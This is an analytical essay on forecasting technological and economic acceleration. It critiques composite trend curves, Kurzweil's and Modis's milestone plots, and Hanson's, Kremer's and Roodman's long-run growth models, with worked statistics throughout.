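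That matters a great deal for forecasts. Take an invented measure that rose more than 100,000-fold between 1950 and 2000, and fit it with each curve:

| Curve | Doubling time | Growth from 2000 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.9 years throughout | 1,300-fold |
| Two-piece exponential | 3.5 years before 1975, 2.5 years after | 4,100-fold |
| Double exponential | 4 years in 1950, 2 in 2000, 1 in 2050 | 400,000-fold |
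| Power function | 4 years in 1950, 2 in 2000, zero in 2050 | 8-million-fold |

If the last three curves start from the same point in 1950, they stay within a factor of two of one another until 2000. It would be hard to tell them apart with old data of the quality available for punch cards or mechanical calculators. By 2030, the highest is about 2,200 times the lowest.

Nobody expects performance to become infinite, so Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue in *The singularity as a phase transition* that a power function with a negative λ is a warning that the trend has to change before a certain date. They cite a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to the world's population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Population growth began to slow in the late 1960s,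 more than half a century before that date. So even a correct warning gives only the latest possible time for the change. For the six technology series, the date was too uncertain to be useful.

The acceleration did not appear to continue in the first few years after the study. Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data on instructions per second per dollar and found that growth was still exponential in 2014. The price of hard-disk storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years, but it rose after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011, and was still comparatively flat in 2014. Growth in the capacity of memory chips, which are not in the six series, had slowed earlier. Capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. A few years of data can't refute a curve fitted to a century,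 but they are a reason not to base forecasts on the steepest curve.

### How many breaks?

Nagy and colleagues object to the two-piece curve even though it scored best. They expect it to predict poorly, because a forecaster who allows one change of trend in the past cannot know that there won't be another in the future. They also quote Jurvetson's warning that people can tell whatever story they like by choosing where to divide a series into segments.

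The objection is right about forecasting, but it also applies to the smooth curves. A power function with a negative λ has to break down before it reaches infinity, so anyone who adopts it must also expect the trend to change. A break is also not always an artefact of curve-fitting. Nordhaus's break in computing came just as electronics was replacing gears and relays, which is a reason to believe in it independent of the fit. Nagy and colleagues, however, decline to interpret the dates of their own breaks as technological revolutions.

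They do offer a theory that would justify a smooth curve. Suppose an innovation requires many independent steps and becomes available only when the last one is finished. Whatever the individual steps are like, the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date usually follows one of three standard mathematical forms. With some further assumptions connecting this probability to cost, performance grows faster than exponentially under one form, exponentially under another and more slowly under the third. The theory is attractive as a common cause because it doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. But it is compatible with all three kinds of growth, so the data have to determine which one applies, and a forecaster learns nothing from it about the future rate beyond what the fitted curve already shows.

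A forecast from a composite trend should therefore include some chance of a break, based on how often trends have survived past transitions.

### Four transitions

If each of the 49 machines on Kurzweil's chart counted as a success, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next machine a 98 percent chance of fitting the trend. But the chart's five technologies have only four transitions between them, so the rule gives the next transition a 5/6, or 83 percent, chance of fitting the trend.

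For several transitions in a row, the rule becomes

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

where n is the number of past transitions, all successful, and k is the number still to come. The chance of three more successes is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. This is slightly higher than 5/6 multiplied by itself three times, which is 58 percent, because each new success would be a reason for more confidence in the next.

Koh and Magee's data add fewer transitions than they seem to. Their six series contain sixteen, but only eight are distinct, because the two measures for each function cover the same technologies. Three of the eight are in storage, two are in transport and three are in computation. Kurzweil's chart already includes the three in computation.

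These probabilities are too high if people chose the series because they had continued. Suppose that in every field each transition has a 50 percent chance of continuing the trend. Out of 160 fields, about ten will get through four transitions without a failure. Anyone who studies only those ten will see 40 successes and no failures, from which Laplace's rule gives 98 percent for the next transition, although the true chance is still 50 percent.

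In the extreme case, the chart-maker was certain to find an unbroken series somewhere, whatever the true chance. Finding one is then no evidence, and the forecaster is left with the rule's starting probabilities of 1/2 for one more transition and 1/4 for three more.

Computing is probably not such an extreme case, because it was an obvious field to study whether or not its trend had continued. Fields may also differ in how reliably they produce successors, and if so, those with unbroken records will tend to be the reliable ones. Accounting for this selection still lowers the estimate from 5/6, but nobody can calculate by how much without a list of the fields that dropped out.

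Laplace's rule also gives no information about the rate of growth after a transition, because it counts each transition only as a success or a failure. All four of Kurzweil's transitions succeeded if success means that performance kept rising. If it means that performance kept rising at about the same rate, the move from mechanical to electronic computing failed, because the rate jumped at Nordhaus's break. Under the first definition, the next transition would count as a success whether computing power per dollar then doubled every year or every four years. Over twenty years, doubling every year would produce a millionfold improvement, while doubling every four years would produce a 32-fold improvement.

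### Forecasts tested against outcomes

Nagy and colleagues fitted their curves to data they already had, and they warn that such fits are unreliable. A stricter test is to forecast the later data using only the earlier data, then compare the forecast with the actual values. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) did this for the cost of 53 technologies.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock:

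y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The forecast starts from the latest cost, not from a line through all the past costs, so a shock has a permanent effect. Farmer and Lafond placed themselves at each possible date in the past, estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost for every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They then compared the errors with what the model predicts:

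mean squared error / K² = ((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past changes used and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. The τ in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which dominates in the long run. With five past changes, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is about 1.5K after one year and 14K after twenty. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year error is about half as large.

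Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. Once Farmer and Lafond added this correlation, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly all horizons. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, though there were fewer data that far out. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

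Fast-improving technologies were also harder to forecast. Yearly shocks were about 10 percent for a technology whose cost fell 10 percent a year, and about 40 percent for one whose cost fell 50 percent a year.

The model's forecast for solar panels shows how wide realistic margins of error are. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt. The model's median forecast for 2024 was $0.27 in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about $0.06 to $1.24. By late 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 per watt, or $0.07 to $0.08 in 2013 dollars, which was far below the median but within the range.

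Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Removing them makes progress look somewhat more predictable than it would have been at the time, because a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

The more important limitation for composite trends is that most of the series follow single products, and many cover only 15 or 20 years. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics and metals, such as polystyrene and ammonia. Others include black-and-white televisions and Japanese beer. If another plastic had replaced polystyrene, it would have had its own series, and the data would not have shown a transition. The study is therefore good evidence that trends continue within a segment, but very little evidence about what happens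 between segments.

DNA sequencing is an exception, because its series tracks the cost of reading a human-sized genome by any method. Around the start of 2008, the large American sequencing centres switched from the method they had used for the Human Genome Project to machines that read millions of fragments at once. In October 2007 the cost was about $7 million. The trend of the previous five years pointed to about $4.5 million a year later, but the cost fell to about $340,000. The forecast was wrong by a factor of 13 within a year, even though a successor had arrived and the improvement had continued. DNA sequencing also has the largest yearly shocks of any technology in the study.

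Later work has mostly looked for better predictors of the same kind of series. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the model above with Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative production instead of time. Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method gave a large error, the other usually did too, and in the same direction, so knowing how production will grow would not prevent most large forecast errors. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of this research at Oxford, which has concentrated on time-series models of performance curves. A comparable test of envelopes would need many functions like those in Koh and Magee's grid, each with several transitions, and a criterion for success fixed in advance.

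### Do technologies take turns?

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis used 14 technologies from four industries to test two assumptions behind the picture of successive S-curves: that each technology follows a single S-curve, and that each successor overtakes the last one once and stays ahead. Neither held as a general rule. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. Sood and Tellis also criticized earlier support for the S-curve for relying partly on circular definitions.

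This makes it harder to recognize a ceiling. A forecaster may see a technology stop improving between jumps, conclude that it is mature and start looking for a successor. This also makes transitions harder to count. Optical disks are the newest storage technology in Koh and Magee's data, but they never replaced magnetic disks as the main storage in computers. Data centres still keep most of their data on magnetic disks.

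Whether a transition has happened can depend on the measure. In Koh and Magee's study of energy, lithium batteries had overtaken lead-acid batteries in energy stored per kilogram by the 1980s or 1990s. No battery had beaten lead-acid in energy stored per dollar, and they saw no consistent trend suggesting that one would. Lithium-ion prices then fell by around 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, and lithium-ion batteries now compete with lead-acid on price in many uses. A forecaster who in 2008 extended the envelope of energy per dollar would have been relying on a technology that was already on sale but still far behind.

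When a technology does follow an S-curve, the usual fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort finds that this can happen even when the data cover the first 30 percent of the curve. A likely reason is that a chance slowdown looks like the approach of a ceiling, while no ceiling can account for a chance acceleration. The error leads forecasters to expect both the end of a segment and the next transition too early.

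Wagenvoort corrects for this by simulating data with a known ceiling, measuring how far the fitted ceiling misses it, and adjusting the estimate from the real data accordingly. He also compiled 120 histories of how technologies spread and found that growth was usually asymmetric, with a longer approach to the ceiling than the logistic curve allows. Forecasts that use this shared shape had well-calibrated margins of error when he tested them on past data.

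These histories track how widely people used a technology, not how well it performed, and his selection procedure keeps only technologies that completed most of their curve. The resulting margins are still very wide, even for solar power, which has decades of data. His median for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 36-fold 90 percent range from 13,000 to 470,000.

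## Milestones from the origin of life to the computer

Kurzweil's longest composite trend starts billions of years before technology existed. The "Countdown to Singularity" plot in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the origin of life, the first mammals, agriculture, the printing press and the computer on one line. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a profound transformation of human capability, which he expects in 2045.

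The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both are logarithmic. If a list dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago and the next event, writing and the wheel, to 4,900 years ago, agriculture sits at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,100 on the vertical. The gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years for events a billion years ago to a few decades for events a century ago, so the points run down towards the present in a nearly straight line.

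Trends in accelerators and computers use a measure of performance, but this one uses only the time between events that somebody considered important. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the rule for selecting those events.

### Fifteen lists

Critics said Kurzweil had picked events that fell on the line. He answered with a second version of the plot that combines fifteen lists, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He pointed out that most of these sources were not about acceleration. The points in this version scatter more but follow the same line.

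Kurzweil got all the lists from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had gathered them for his own work. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, prints thirteen of them with their dates. He found them in books, in encyclopedias and on university websites, and wrote the thirteenth himself. He also supplied many of the dates. He assigned precise years to Sagan's events and the museum's, and dated every event on a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had sent him without dates. Boyer's "first humans" and "widespread use of stone tools" have exactly the same dates as Sagan's, but Modis chose both sets of dates, so the match is not independent confirmation. Elsewhere the lists differ widely. One puts the invention of writing 40,000 years ago and others put it about 5,000 years ago, an eightfold difference that is hard to see on a chart spanning ten powers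 of ten.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objects to how Kurzweil used his data. He complains that the fifteenth "independent" source was just the average of thirteen others. Modis's own list consisted of guesses, and the other lists had influenced both it and his dates for Boyer. One source was a web page that a biology professor had posted for a class. Modis also objects to Kurzweil's use of R² on his charts as a sign of quality, because a steep line and an almost flat one are perfectly correlated, with an R² of 1, even though neither describes the other well.

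### Two curves through the same milestones

Modis had his own reading of the milestones. He defined the importance of a milestone as

importance = complexity added × time to the next milestone

and assumed that all major milestones are equally important. The complexity that each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap after it. This means his "complexity" is not a separate measurement that could confirm the trend, because it is the same gap turned upside down.

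Modis merged the dates into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve to their complexity. The S-curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30, which is a weak basis for choosing between models. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he dates the exponential's next milestones to 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022, and the S-curve's to 2033 and 2078. Because an S-curve is symmetrical, he also concluded that the universe has about another 15 billion years to go.

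Modis, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, found no milestone at any of the dates the exponential had forecast. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as the latest milestone, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve had forecast. AI came only 28 years after the Internet, the shortest gap in his new list of 14 milestones, so by his own measure the growth of complexity was still accelerating at the last point he could calculate. He nevertheless thinks the peak is about now, whereas his 2002 curve had peaked around 1990, and he expects the next milestone around 2050.

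No one set a rule in advance for what would count as a milestone. Modis recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet.

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, fitted a different curve to the canonical milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divides one year by the gap after each event, which gives a rate of events per year, and finds

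rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

where t is the year. This is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2029, and its R² is 0.999. He notes that Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential although the data show something steeper. Kurzweil has said that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. About 45 years separate the milestone of nuclear energy and the transistor from that of the Internet, so a century earlier, at that rate of doubling, the gap would have been 46,000 years.

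Korotayev then tried a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got almost the same equation, with an exponent of 1.01 and a singular date of 2027. Von Foerster's hyperbola for world population has the same form, and population growth left that curve decades before its singular date. Korotayev therefore interprets the singular date as a sign of a turning point, after which evolution slows down, and not as a sign of an explosion. He thinks the slowdown began some decades ago. From largely the same milestone dates, Kurzweil expects technology to take off, while Modis and Korotayev expect it to slow.

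### How a list can produce the line

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's countdown plot stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that the plot shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that nobody can validly extend a line on two logarithmic axes. His reply is reasonable, but it means the plot is not a forecast. There is also reason to doubt that the plot shows past acceleration.

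Suppose people list about the same number of events for each tenfold step back in time. A list might then contain events 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units ago:

| Age of the event | Time to the next event | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 54 | 2/3 |
| 27 | 18 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

If each event is r times as old as the next, then

gap = age × (1 − 1/r)

and taking logarithms gives

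log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/r)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. The derivation does not use the true pace of change. Even if equally important events happened at a steady rate of one per unit of time, a chart made by people who remembered only the five in the list would show perfect acceleration.

Korotayev's equation has the same form. The rate is one divided by the gap between events, so the gap is about half the time remaining until 2029. For old events, that remaining time is nearly equal to their age. Moving the singular date from 2029 to 2000 changes the remaining time by 0.3 percent for agriculture and by far less for anything earlier, so only the last few events determine the date. Korotayev was especially impressed that the exponent was so close to 1 for both lists, but equal numbers of events per tenfold step in time would automatically give an exponent of 1.

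The high R² is also to be expected. An event's successor has to come before the present, so the gap between the two can never be longer than the first event's age. In the canonical list, from the formation of the Milky Way onwards, the gap is always between a third and nine-tenths of the age, and typically about half. The ages run from 50 years to 10 billion years. Because the ages vary so much and the ratio of gap to age varies so little, R² will be above 0.99 whatever the cause.

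Whether people really make lists this way can be checked by counting:

| Years ago | Sagan | Modis's own list | Panov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 billion | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million–1 billion | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 10–100 million | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–10 million | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000–1 million | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 100–1,000 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Modis's and Panov's lists each have between two and four events in every row, as the derivation assumes. Sagan's does not, because he was filling in a calendar that compressed the history of the universe into one year, with a day standing for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. He listed roughly one event a day for the second half of December and one a second for the last ten seconds of the year. Within each of those stretches, his events are evenly spaced and show no acceleration, because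 the calendar's format determined how fast history seemed to move.

Modis's method had a similar effect on the canonical list. He sorted all the dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically towards the past, sized to hold one cluster each, and turned each cluster into a milestone. He says the clusters suggested the buckets, but taking one milestone from each bucket tends to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale. Korotayev fitted his first hyperbola to this list.

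In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests why people might make lists like this without intending to. Both memory and history books, he writes, may give equal space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. In his own list, the gaps in human history halve repeatedly and converge around 2040. He warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see this happen. He also imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at the printing press (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, this historian would expect history to converge around 1540.

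Modis similarly concedes in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern of his milestones.

### Do independent lists help?

Using many lists protects against one author's odd choices. If every list has the same bias b, and the lists also differ from one another at random with a variance of s², the expected squared error of the average of n lists is

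b² + s²/n

Averaging thirteen lists reduces the random part of the squared error to a thirteenth but leaves b², the square of their shared bias, unchanged. Schmidhuber makes this point about Kurzweil's historians, who are all contemporaries and so look back from nearly the same date.

Korotayev has a better case than Kurzweil did that the lists of milestones he compares are independent. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, and their first lists have no source in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian works. Korotayev says he began to take such calculations seriously only when the two lists gave almost the same equation.

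But he also shows that the lists mostly contain different events. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both, and the lists hardly correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. If evolution had gone through a few great jumps, two experts working separately should have found many of the same ones. Instead, Modis and Panov chose mostly different events with similar spacing. Real acceleration could produce this pattern if each period offered many comparable events to choose from. A shared habit of giving each tenfold step two or three entries would also produce it, even if they chose the events almost at random.

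### Fourteen blades by 2100

It is easy to fit a curve to a few accelerating dates, even without any bias of memory. In March 2006 *The Economist* plotted the number of blades on a razor against the year each new design appeared. Rayner recounts in *Waiting for the razor-blade singularity* that the second blade took about seventy years to arrive, the third twenty or so more, and the fourth only a few. Gillette's five-bladed Fusion arrived in 2006. The satirical newspaper *The Onion* had already predicted it as a joke, according to Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades*.

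*The Economist* offered two curves, quoted in Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006). On a power law, the razor with 14 blades would arrive in 2100. The recent burst of new designs, however, suggested a hyperbola. Here is a simple one:

blades = 129 / (2031.8 − t)

A hyperbola fitted to the number of blades on a razor passes through one blade in 1903 and five in 2006. It gives 2.1 blades for 1971, when the actual number was two, 3.8 for 1998, when it was three, and 4.5 for 2003, when it was four. That is a good fit for a formula with two constants. The curve reaches infinity in late 2031, within three years of Korotayev's date for the history of life.

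The same formula gives about 27 blades for the end of 2026. Gillette's main razors still have five, and a few other makers sell razors with six or seven. The curve failed because a fourth blade does nothing to make a fifth easier to invent or more useful. A biased list was not the cause, since it left out no razors. The burst of new designs probably came from competition between two manufacturers, which gave no reason to expect a hyperbola.

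### Does each stage speed up the next?

Kurzweil does propose a mechanism for his milestones, which is that each stage of evolution builds on the last. Once cells had DNA, evolution could store its results and add to them. Writing and printing did the same for knowledge, and computers now help engineers to design better computers. If each stage makes the next one come three times sooner, real history will have gaps of 54, 18, 6 and 2 units, exactly as in the worked example. Korotayev expresses the same idea as a differential equation in which the rate y feeds back on itself:

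dy/dt = y² / 2.054

Doubling the rate of change makes it accelerate four times as fast.

This is plausible for the human part of the line. Few historians would deny that more has changed since 1800 than in a typical two centuries of the Stone Age. The population figures also support Korotayev's case because they are estimates of a quantity, not a selection of memorable events, although they cover only a small part of the four billion years. The mechanism is much less convincing for the earlier part. It is not obvious why flowering plants should have made the first primates appear sooner. One of Modis's milestones includes the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and earlier life on Earth cannot have made the asteroid arrive sooner. A common cause for the whole line would have to explain why that milestone fits as well as the others.

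Comparing lists drawn up at different dates could separate real acceleration from a bias towards recent events, which produce the same line on a single chart. Real acceleration would give the same singular date whenever the list was drawn up, while the bias would always give a date shortly after the list was made. Histories written around 1800 would be a good test. On Korotayev's curve, milestones in 1800 were coming about 110 years apart, so such a history should include fewer than one milestone between 1700 and 1790. A writer who gave each tenfold step back in time equal space would have included about three.

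Researchers could also remove the list-maker's judgment. They could count only events that changed a measured quantity, such as energy use per person, by a factor chosen beforehand. Or they could ask judges to compare the effects of pairs of events from undated descriptions.

The third kind of evidence is what happened after the lists were made. Starting from the Internet in 1995, Korotayev's equation puts the next milestones around 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis lists only one milestone since 1995, in 2023. This fits the slowdown that both expected and counts against continued acceleration, but a list-maker's habit of ending with a recent event could explain it equally well. The newest milestone on Modis's list was five years old in 2000 and three years old in 2026.

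## World economic growth as a series of growth modes

The milestone plots counted events that somebody had judged important. The economist Robin Hanson looked for a similar pattern in world economic output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described the past two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. He used the differences between them to project a fourth, in which the economy might double every two weeks. The figures used here are from the paper's May 2000 revision.

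### Three modes

Hanson started from estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who had combined population figures going back to 1 million BC with a rule for inferring income per person from population growth. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson instead used population estimates of 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

His simplest model adds up several exponentials:

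W(t) = a₁·2^(t/D₁) + a₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

W is world output, and each term has its own starting size a and doubling time D. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice and still overtake the rest. With four terms the average error was 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But one term, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the industrial revolution. Hanson preferred a model with three terms and a different way of combining them:

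W = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

x is the output of the old economy and y is the output of the new one. If a is 1, W is the sum of x and y. The growth rate of W is an average of the two economies' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so a small a makes the transition slow. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. At 0.094, the new economy's weight takes about 430 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

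| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 | 144 times |

Because the transition to industry was so slow, industry became dominant only in 2020, and around 2000 the economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3 years.

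Hanson suggests that a new growth mode begins as a fast-growing process inside the old economy. Most such processes slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, but very occasionally one transforms it. He suggests that organized science may have been the process that led to the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, while world output in 1750 took about a century to double.

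### Projecting the ratios

Hanson did not extend any of these curves. He assumed instead that the next transition would resemble earlier ones in how much growth came before it and how much faster growth became after it. Dividing industry's 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. For the date, he supposed that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode:

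2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 ≈ 2068

That calculation uses farming's 7.6 doublings. His own dates, from unrounded figures, are 2067 using farming, 2075 using hunting and 2120 using brains. When he counted the total growth of output instead, the dates were 1996 using hunting and 1976 using farming, both already past, and 2072 using brains.

Hanson called the doubling times "remarkably precise", but three modes provide only two transitions. If the speed-ups of 246 and 144 are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95 percent prediction interval for a third draw puts the next doubling time between 49 minutes and 12 years. Adding the speed-up from the growth of animal brains to hunting narrows this to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the precision therefore comes from a series on animal brain size, which Hanson admits is not obviously comparable with world output.

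The forecast also depends on the choice of model. The four-term sum gives doubling times from 18 days to four years and dates from 1963 to 2162. When Hanson announced his first results in June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years within about 50 years.

One can also test the method on the previous transition. A forecaster who knew only the change from hunting to farming would have divided 909 years by 246 and predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years for industry, fairly close to the actual 6.3. But by assuming that farming would last 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, the forecaster would have predicted that industry would become dominant around AD 3235, more than 1,200 years too late. Hanson ran a similar check by fitting his preferred model to data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but gave 2060 as the date industry would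 become dominant. He concluded that timing is harder to estimate than growth rates.

Hanson also cautioned that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits, which would make a faster mode impossible, and that the past modes may not be comparable with the next one. He found it hard to see in detail how an economy could grow so fast, though he pointed out that computer hardware already doubled every one to two years and might come to replace most human labour. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

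### More people, more ideas, more people

The main alternative explains the whole record by one mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas. He combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income falls back to a fixed level. Output is

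Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

where A is technology, p is population, T is land and α is labour's share. With land fixed and income per person constant, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share is a third, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 10 percent improvement supports 33 percent more people. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is each person's inventiveness, so

growth rate of population = g·p / (1 − α)

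Growth is proportional to population, which makes the curve a hyperbola.

Kremer also tested the mechanism on societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. This is better evidence than another fit to the same world data, but it comes from a few cases, and larger landmasses also offer more plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain the pattern.

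Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output and added random shocks that feed into later growth:

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects investment and δ depreciation. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and output becomes infinite in finite time if B is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 32 percent less time than the one before. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations of the fitted model that start from output in 10,000 BC. In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047.

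Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, but he does not expect infinite output. In one simulation he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output collapsed to zero instead of exploding.

### Why the same data fit both

Hanson's steps lie close to a single curve. Output doubled 8.9 times during hunting, and growth then became 2^7.9 times faster. Output doubled 7.6 times during farming, and growth then became 2^7.2 times faster. If one law had produced both changes, B would be 7.9/8.9, or 0.89, for the first and 7.2/7.6, or 0.95, for the second, both close to Kremer's value of 1. Evenly spaced jumps of similar size look like a smooth trend on a coarse enough scale. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) finds the industrial revolution almost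 perfectly on trend in a crude plot of doubling time against world output.

To tell a staircase from a ramp, one has to look inside a step. Kremer's law requires growth divided by population to stay constant, and most of the figures below come from his table:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9% |
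| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 8,300 | about 0.8% | 0.1% |

The law fits the period from AD 1000 to 1960 well, apart from times of plague and war. Population rose elevenfold, and its growth rate rose roughly in proportion. The fit is poor between 4000 BC and AD 1000, when population rose 38-fold but growth showed no upward trend. It averaged about 0.07 percent a year, close to the constant rate of Hanson's farming mode.

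The forecasts differ because a single law implies that the growth rate should already be rising with every doubling, while Hanson's reading allows it to stay steady for decades and then jump more than a hundredfold. Roodman points out that Hanson's reading would also lead to a singularity if the jumps continued, since each mode would be far shorter than the last.

### How good are the early figures?

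Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early data cannot support a single law. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700, he got an interval for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He puts little weight on this result either, because the data are so poor.

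The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the post, agreed that the figure for AD 1 is critical. On Kremer's numbers, population grew 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500, so growth sped up. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed. One database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 75 percent in either direction for that year.

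Roodman had tested for errors of this kind by raising or lowering all his figures, the oldest ones most. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors all running in the same direction would not change the forecast much, but the test does not show what happens if a single important figure is wrong.

Christiano did not think that bad data favoured separate modes over a smooth law. He argued that if historians' numbers are guesswork, so is the folk history in which farming and industry arrived as sudden breaks, and that the smooth law has fewer parameters to adjust. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this criticism.

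Garfinkel argued that the industrial revolution was a change of regime. It began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made negligible technological progress. Farming economies grew mainly by clearing land and spreading crops, and they got nearly all their energy from plants, whereas industrial economies have fossil fuels and organized research. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden break harder to explain, because something has to make them all change together. Garfinkel offered as an example the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised British wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines led to systematic research.

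Jones's *Growth Over the Very Long Run* combines the two readings. Its model includes the feedback between people and ideas, but in the simulation the most important factor in the transition to modern growth is a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors. This is a reasonable compromise, though it means the feedback alone does not determine when the transition happens.

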